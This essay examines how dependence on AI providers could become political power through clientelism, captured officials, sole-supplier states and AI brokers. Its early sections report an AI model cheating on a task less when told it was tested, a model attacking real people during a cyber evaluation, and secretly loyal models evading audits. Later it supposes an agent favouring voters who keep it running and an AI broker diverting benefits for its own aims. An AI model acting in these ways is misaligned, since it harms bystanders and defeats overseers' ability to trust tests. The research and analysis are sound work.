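Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, based on tests of models before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

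A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. During its own audits, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings for signs that awareness of being tested influenced the model. It linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

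A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

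Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks nothing is real. By the same logic, a high rate of power-seeking in Azarm and Wei's tests would have been strong evidence of a problem, but the low rate they found is only mildly reassuring.

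### What developers tell their models

Developers publish rules on how their models should behave and what people may use them for. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's prohibit eroding participation in civic life. In its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted by cheema).

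Rules like these should work best against flagrant requests, such as a general asking for help cancelling an election. They offer less protection against many small favours, which are more likely under the formal models. Suppose an AI company wants a sentence changed in a procurement rule and asks its own AI model to draft the new wording. Lobbying is legal, and the model has no good reason to refuse. It could help with fifty such requests in separate conversations without any of them revealing that officials were agreeing because they feared losing the service.

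The company also writes the rules and can change them. A faction inside the company that controlled training could produce a version of the model without the rules, and anyone with the skill and computers to retrain an open-weight model can do the same. The rules therefore protect better against misuse by customers than against misuse by the company.

It is hard to measure how well models follow these rules. *PowerBench* comes close by measuring how much a model helps users who want to shift power, but it doesn't cover power that the model seeks for itself. Azarm and Wei cover that, but only for the task of running computers. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that a model follows a rule because it expects a reward for doing so, and a good score on either test wouldn't rule that out.

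### Hidden loyalty

A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. For example, a ministry might compare contract bids using a model that is loyal to the owner of one of the bidders. The model could score that firm slightly higher each time and give plausible reasons. Officials who checked a single decision would see a reasonable judgment or, at worst, an ordinary mistake.

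Nobody asks the ministry for anything, so it has no chance to refuse, and whoever the model is loyal to doesn't need to threaten anyone or find out who complied. This differs from clientelism. Being able to leave the service doesn't help much, since the ministry has no reason to leave one that seems neutral. Dependence still matters because it determines how many decisions go through the model. Officials who no longer compare bids themselves will also find it harder to notice that something is wrong.

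In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty to one politician. They trained small open models to encourage users towards extreme actions that would benefit that politician, but only in particular circumstances. In new conversations that fitted those circumstances, the models did so about 70% of the time. They almost never encouraged such actions on behalf of other politicians, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

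Auditors who could only talk to the models, and didn't know which politician to ask about, could not reliably tell those that favoured a politician from normal ones. Knowing the politician's name helped a little, but the best detection rate from a standard set of questions was still 17%. Screening the training data worked better. Normally, a ministry that buys access to a model can't see that data, so it would have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor the developer lets in.

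In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Judge Lin said the government hadn't explained why its own tests would miss judgments that a supplier had secretly trained into a model. Lamerton and Roger's experiment offers a possible explanation, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did this. The models they tested were far smaller than Claude, the audits were small, and methods that examine a model's internal workings might detect such training better.

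An auditor with a list of suspected beneficiaries can test each one, for instance by giving the model the same bids with the firms' names swapped. But checking 100 possible beneficiaries in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 100,000 conversations, and would still miss a beneficiary nobody had thought of. Lamerton and Roger took up the problem because other researchers had warned that hidden loyalties could help a small group carry out a coup. A loyalty that only steered contracts could last longer, since no dramatic event would expose it.

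### An experiment still to be done

None of these tests shows a model building a political following through the service it provides. In the persuasion experiments, strangers had brief conversations and researchers set the goal. Azarm and Wei's models looked after computers and had no clients. Building a following takes longer than a brief conversation and requires people who would lose something if the help stopped.

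A closer test would put an AI agent in charge of something scarce. The agent might run a simulated advice office with 40 appointments a week for 100 households, in a town about to vote on whether to replace it. In a second version, the town would vote on a new park instead. Researchers could see whether the agent gave more appointments to households that wanted to keep it, or hinted that future help depended on the vote. Comparing the two versions would show whether it did so only when its own position was at stake. Researchers would also need a version in which the agent's owner asked it to favour supporters, to see whether it refused.

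Tests with simulated households could show what the agent would try, but researchers would need real people to find out whether it worked. The agent might also share out the appointments fairly only because it suspected a test. Records from real services would avoid this problem if the companies running them let outsiders check who got help first.

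## Routes from service to political power

No experiment has yet shown an AI model building a political following, so any account of how a service could turn into power must rely on reasoning about incentives. In Emerson's terms, one side gains an advantage over another by becoming more needed or by needing the other less. Clientelism depends on people needing the patron, while most published arguments about AI describe rulers and companies that stop needing people.

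### Rulers who need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments depend on their citizens to pay taxes, fight in wars and carry out orders, which officials sometimes refuse to do. Even an autocrat therefore has a reason to keep much of the population healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit's team suggests that this need may protect people even more than elections do. If AI systems did most of the work, and taxes on AI profits paid for the government, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, as long as each ministry and company kept choosing the cheaper or more capable option.

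The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), compares governments funded by AI companies to oil states. It argues that a ruler funded by oil gains little by building schools, because educated citizens don't bring in more oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that when taxes on AI companies reach similar shares, governments will have started to lose interest in their people. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, and some attribute the apparent pattern to the history of the Middle East and North Africa.

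Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power by force. Today, a general who wants to stage a coup has to persuade soldiers to join in or stand aside. Advanced AI could remove that need by giving him AI staff and robots that obey only him, systems that are secretly loyal to him, or exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and weapons design. None of these routes requires anyone to depend on his services, and all three assume AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out.

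### Providers that people can't do without

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, gives the published account closest to clientelism. He describes an unlikely but disastrous future in which advanced AI remains expensive and secret, so a few companies control it, and those companies become closely tied to the security services. They could then punish a person or firm by denying access to the best models, or disrupt a whole country as a national strike does. He also expects them to spend money on lobbying, persuasion and patron-client relationships. In a separate part of his argument, which doesn't involve dependence on a provider, elites who no longer need workers stop supporting public education and other reforms that workers won in the past.

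*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group could seize institutions, become rich enough to bypass them, or make it harder for everyone else to understand what is happening and organise against it. Dependence on a provider matters most to the last of these, because people who rely on AI to make sense of events can't easily notice if it misleads them.

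Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a company controlling indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments. They note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. They also write that a society that could no longer function without AI would find it hard to reverse such a concentration of power.

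These works all argue from incentives, historical parallels and invented scenarios, and none shows how often a supplier has gained power in this way. They are most useful for identifying what would have to happen for dependence to lead to political power. It could do so by at least four routes, each of which fails if any of its conditions doesn't hold.

### A following of people who live on the service

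A provider might build a mass following among people who get their income, care or advice from it. This route from service to power depends on five conditions. Wages and public benefits must leave a need for the provider to fill. Rivals must be worse, too expensive or under the same control. The law and the provider's own staff must let it demand political support, and users must at least believe that it can find out who complied. The election must also be close enough for users' votes to decide it.

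The provider could be a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI took people's jobs and the state supported them with the proceeds from AI, the state would gain economic leverage over them while they lost theirs over the state.

Suppose a million people vote in an election that one candidate would win by 52% to 48%, and the provider wants the other candidate to win. Each voter who switches sides narrows the 40,000-vote gap by two, so 20,001 people must switch. If 300,000 voters depend on the service and they divide like everyone else, 156,000 of them favour the front-runner. The provider needs about 13% of that group to switch, which is under 7% of all the voters who depend on the service.

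Stokes's game, with the exit option added, gives a rough estimate of whether enough of the 156,000 would switch. Suppose the service is worth €1,000 to each user over a four-year term, and the cost to the 156,000 of voting against their own preference is spread evenly between zero and €2,000. Suppose also that they value the next term's service 0.8 times as much as this term's, and think the provider has a one-in-four chance of discovering a vote against its candidate. Under these assumptions, people switch if their cost is below €500, half the value of the service. A quarter of them, or 39,000 people, would therefore switch, nearly twice as many as the provider needs.

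The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest cost a voter would accept | Voters who switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | 39,000 |
| A rival could replace half of the service | €250 | 19,500 |
| A rival could replace four-fifths of it | €100 | 7,800 |
| Voters put the chance of discovery at one in 20 | €167 | 13,000 |
| Courts reliably enforce a right to the service | €0 | 0 |

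Any of these changes would let the front-runner win, though by only 1,000 votes if a rival could replace half of the service.

People who live on the provider's payments are much harder to protect. If the provider pays each of them €10,000 a year, they stand to lose €40,000 over the term. Even if they put the chance that it discovers how they voted at one in 100, 120,000 of them would switch. That chance would have to fall to about one in 600 before the front-runner was safe. If the chance stayed at one in four, a rival would have to replace almost 99% of the income. These numbers are invented, but a secret ballot and a choice of suppliers probably protect subscribers of a useful chatbot much better than people with no other income.

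A legal right to the payments would still work if courts enforced it and the election's winner couldn't repeal it. If the front-runner had promised to end the payments, recipients would have their own reason to vote against him, and a secret ballot wouldn't help him.

Landlords in the American South gave their farm workers benefits such as loans, housing, medical care and help in old age, according to *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999). In return, they expected loyal work. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (Alston and Ferrie, 1985) argues that southern legislators resisted public pensions and unemployment insurance in the 1930s because these programmes would have given workers some of the same benefits by right and made them less loyal. The landlords wanted labour more than votes, but a provider that wanted votes would have the same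 reason to oppose a public alternative.

### Officials who follow the system's advice

A provider could influence a government through a few hundred officials instead of tens of thousands of voters. For this to work, the officials would have to rely on the provider's AI for work they could no longer do themselves, and follow its advice without checking it independently. The advice would also have to be consistently biased towards somebody's interests. If any of these conditions failed, the officials might still use the system every day, but it would give nobody lasting control over them.

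*Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. 80,000 Hours gives a more detailed example with an invented company, Apex AI. Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that runs all American AI development, and it supplies the council's security, data analysis and advice. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. When members of the public ask their own AI advisers, the advisers tell them the merger serves the national interest, but most of these advisers come from the two companies that want to merge.

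This story isn't an example of clientelism because nobody in it threatens to withdraw anything. It could become one if council members noticed the bias but kept quiet because they couldn't do their jobs without Apex.

Even a small bias in a service could be enough to gain political power. Suppose a ministry decides 1,000 grant applications a year, and 50 of them are almost tied. An AI system with a hidden loyalty could favour its owner's friends in only those 50. An auditor who checked 20 files at random would, on average, see only one of the 50. A second AI system could help if officials put the same question to both and investigated disagreements, though two systems trained on similar material might share a bias.

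Having several suppliers doesn't help if everyone uses the same one. In a scenario from Forethought, military officers can choose among several AI advisers, but most use the same one because it is better than the rest. Plotters hack it and make it tell all its users at once that a coup already has wide support. The officers believe it and don't resist. To reduce such risks, Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems.

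Dependence matters here mainly after someone discovers the system's bias. An official who can still do the work herself can stop using the system that day, but one who can't must either keep using a system she no longer trusts or stop making decisions until she finds another.

### A state with only one supplier

A supplier could also bargain directly with a government that can't run its army or finances without the supplier's service. The government must first hand over an essential function and lose its other ways of performing it. The supplier must then be able to stop or weaken the service faster than the government can replace it, and be out of reach of the government's courts and police. Finally, meeting the supplier's demand must harm the government less than the disruption would.

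In what economists call a "hold-up problem", a customer reorganises its work around one supplier, which then raises its price because switching has become expensive. Carvalho expects AI companies to take other firms' profits in this way once those firms have cut their staff. A government in the same position could end up making policy concessions to its supplier as well as paying more.

For an army, the time needed to switch suppliers may matter more than the cost. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in less than eight months, but it had three other suppliers and a model that Anthropic couldn't switch off. A small country whose air defences ran on a foreign company's servers might have neither. If the company could cut off service within a day and a replacement took eight months, the country would be almost undefended until the replacement was ready. During a war, the country might accept nearly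 any demand to avoid that.

A government could depend on the software that collects its taxes or on the taxes that AI companies pay. Carvalho expects automation to reduce income tax revenue just as more people need welfare. The government would have to make a deal with the AI companies to replace it, and the companies would gain a say in how the government spent the money.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise:

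$$\max\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, so $\alpha$ is about 0.4. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, taxes on work could raise at most 46% of GDP. If workers' share fell to 10%, the limit would fall below 10% of GDP, which is less than most rich countries' governments spend.

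The comparison with oil states is weaker here, because oil fields can't move. A ruler with oil under his territory controls the money and can act as a patron to his people. A government that depends on taxes from a foreign AI company may be closer to the company's client, because the company can record its profits in a country with lower taxes. Citizens who depend on that government would then depend indirectly on the company.

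Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in the country where people use the service. A company couldn't avoid this tax by moving its headquarters, although they acknowledge that the countries where AI companies are based might block it.

### An AI that replaces the brokers

A party or ruler that already practises clientelism could replace its human brokers with AI. This requires less change than the other routes, because the patron already has benefits to give out and wants to know who complied. The AI would have to reach clients, deliver benefits and judge loyalty about as well as the brokers did.

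At first, this would probably strengthen the ruler. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse an order or expose it. Stead and Hobbs say the same of the generals and senior officials who keep a head of state in power but could also remove them. An AI system that was loyal only to the ruler wouldn't leak an order, keep some of the food or take its clients to a rival party.

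A ruler who replaces human brokers with an obedient AI system may come to depend on whoever supplies it. A party with 25,000 human brokers loses little when one leaves, but if it replaces them all with one company's AI, it could lose contact with every client at once. The supplier could then make demands that no single broker could, provided that it can withdraw the system and the party can't quickly rehire its old brokers. The party could reduce this risk by running the system on its own machines and keeping a separate copy of its client records.

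This position would be unusually useful to an AI system with aims of its own, because the party would already have told it to make benefits conditional on support and to monitor voters. The system would only need to divert some of the benefits or reports to its own purposes without the party noticing, as human brokers have often done for much smaller rewards.

### Competition, regulation and backlash

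Carvalho largely accepts that competition between AI companies would keep any of them from gaining this kind of power if advanced AI became cheap. If small organisations and even individuals could run powerful models on their own computers, threats to cut them off would lose their force. He thought this future had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025.

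Companies could still gain power by controlling the applications people use, even if the models behind them were cheap. Internet users, for example, can choose among many websites but mostly rely on a few large platforms. A government might also restrict powerful models for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competition. And competition helps only customers who can switch providers, which is harder for an army in the middle of a war than for an ordinary subscriber.

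Governments can also regulate or seize a supplier. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason power might remain widely distributed, since people who already have power will fight to keep it. But this works best against a domestic company that the government doesn't yet depend on. Seizure also transfers the company's power instead of removing it. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government control of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A citizen who lives on AI-supplied income may be no freer if a minister, rather than a chief executive, controls the payments.

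A third objection is that people would be furious if a provider openly demanded their votes. In the election example, 39,000 people switch, and the provider's candidate wins by 519,000 votes to 481,000. But if the demand became public, she would lose if 19,001 of the 480,000 people who had favoured her from the start, fewer than 4%, changed sides in disgust. A provider would need to be very confident that its demand would stay secret, and a demand that reaches 300,000 people would almost certainly leak.

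The provider could try to punish people quietly instead. Carvalho notes that people who refused to comply might find it hard to prove that someone had handicapped their AI agents. But a punishment works only if people know about it, which brings back the risk of a backlash. That risk is greatest for a provider that wants a mass following. A company that privately pressures one defence minister runs much less risk, because the minister may also want to hide how much the army depends on the company.

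### A patron that no longer needs clients

The last objection is that a patron might stop needing its clients. Clients can bargain because they have something the patron wants, such as votes for a party, labour for a landlord or money for a company. If a company or ruler became so powerful that it needed none of these, it would have no reason to keep providing services in return. The four routes might then lead to a kind of power that no longer involves clients.

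A patron's needs can change, as they did on cotton farms in the American South. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that landlords benefited from doing favours for workers while they needed many reliable ones, because loyal workers required less supervision and were less likely to leave. Once machines began to pick the cotton in the 1950s, landlords had little reason to keep offering favours. They also had less reason to oppose public welfare, which could relieve them of caring for old and poor workers.

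Critics have questioned the timing. In a review published by the Independent Institute, one asks why southern members of Congress stopped defending parts of the old system before cotton-picking machines were widespread. Other political changes may have mattered as much as the machines. Even if Alston and Ferrie are right, when the landlords lost interest, workers could look for jobs in the cities, and the federal government was expanding its welfare programmes. If AI made most people's work unnecessary at about the same time, there might be no other employers, and the government might be the patron that no longer needed them.

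Oil states show that rulers who don't need their people's work may still provide for them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained in deep poverty. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

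Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from threats to the ruler. Oman's government faced serious subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. The ruler didn't need their taxes, but he did need them to stay out of a revolt. How much a patron gives also matters. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent violence, while sharing a small part can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent violence better than payments to local governments.

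AI could weaken this protection too. The Intelligence Curse argues that a government with advanced AI could spot almost any serious plot early, and that cheap autonomous drones might make armed revolt hopeless. It adds that a ruler who buys off his people can return to repression once the danger has passed. An autocrat with such tools could stop paying people with little fear of how they would respond.

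Norway has also used its oil wealth to benefit its people, but for a different reason. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy and a well-run civil service with little corruption. Norwegian politicians still need votes to stay in office, wherever the government's money comes from. For the same reason, a party leader in a working democracy always needs clients to some extent. The danger comes from patrons who can keep power without winning elections, such as a ruler with an automated army or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

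Dependence would matter most during a transition, when the provider is becoming hard to replace but still needs customers, votes or permission to operate. For example, ten million subscribers who each pay €240 a year bring a company €2.4 billion. If the company's revenue is €4.8 billion, they could halve it by leaving together. If its revenue grows to €240 billion because AI agents do most of the economy's work, the same boycott would cost it 1%. The subscribers might need the service far more by then, but they would have much less bargaining power.

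If clients expect that the patron will one day stop needing them, its hold over them weakens before that day comes. In Stokes's game, a patron that catches one defection in ten, and whose clients value next year's benefit at 0.9 times this year's, can turn 0.47 of the benefit into obedience. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that the patron will stop needing clients and end the benefit, however loyal they have been, the share falls to 0.20, because obedience is less likely to secure future benefits. The patron therefore has a reason to promise that it will always look after its clients, though they have reason to doubt the promise.

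A powerful provider might keep supporting people anyway. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could create so much wealth that a small ruling group could easily let everyone live well, and that leaders who felt completely secure would have less reason to repress anyone. It doesn't find these arguments very convincing, but thinks they are worth weighing. Even if the arguments are right, people would rely on the leaders' goodwill and would have no vote, labour or money to withhold if the leaders changed their minds.

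Clients are therefore better off asking early for things that a patron can't easily take back. A ministry could demand a copy of the model to run on its own computers. Citizens could demand shares in AI companies, or a right to an income that no single government can repeal. A company competing for its first government contract might agree to such terms to beat its rivals. Ten years later, the company would have little reason to agree if it no longer needed the contract and the ministry had no other supplier.
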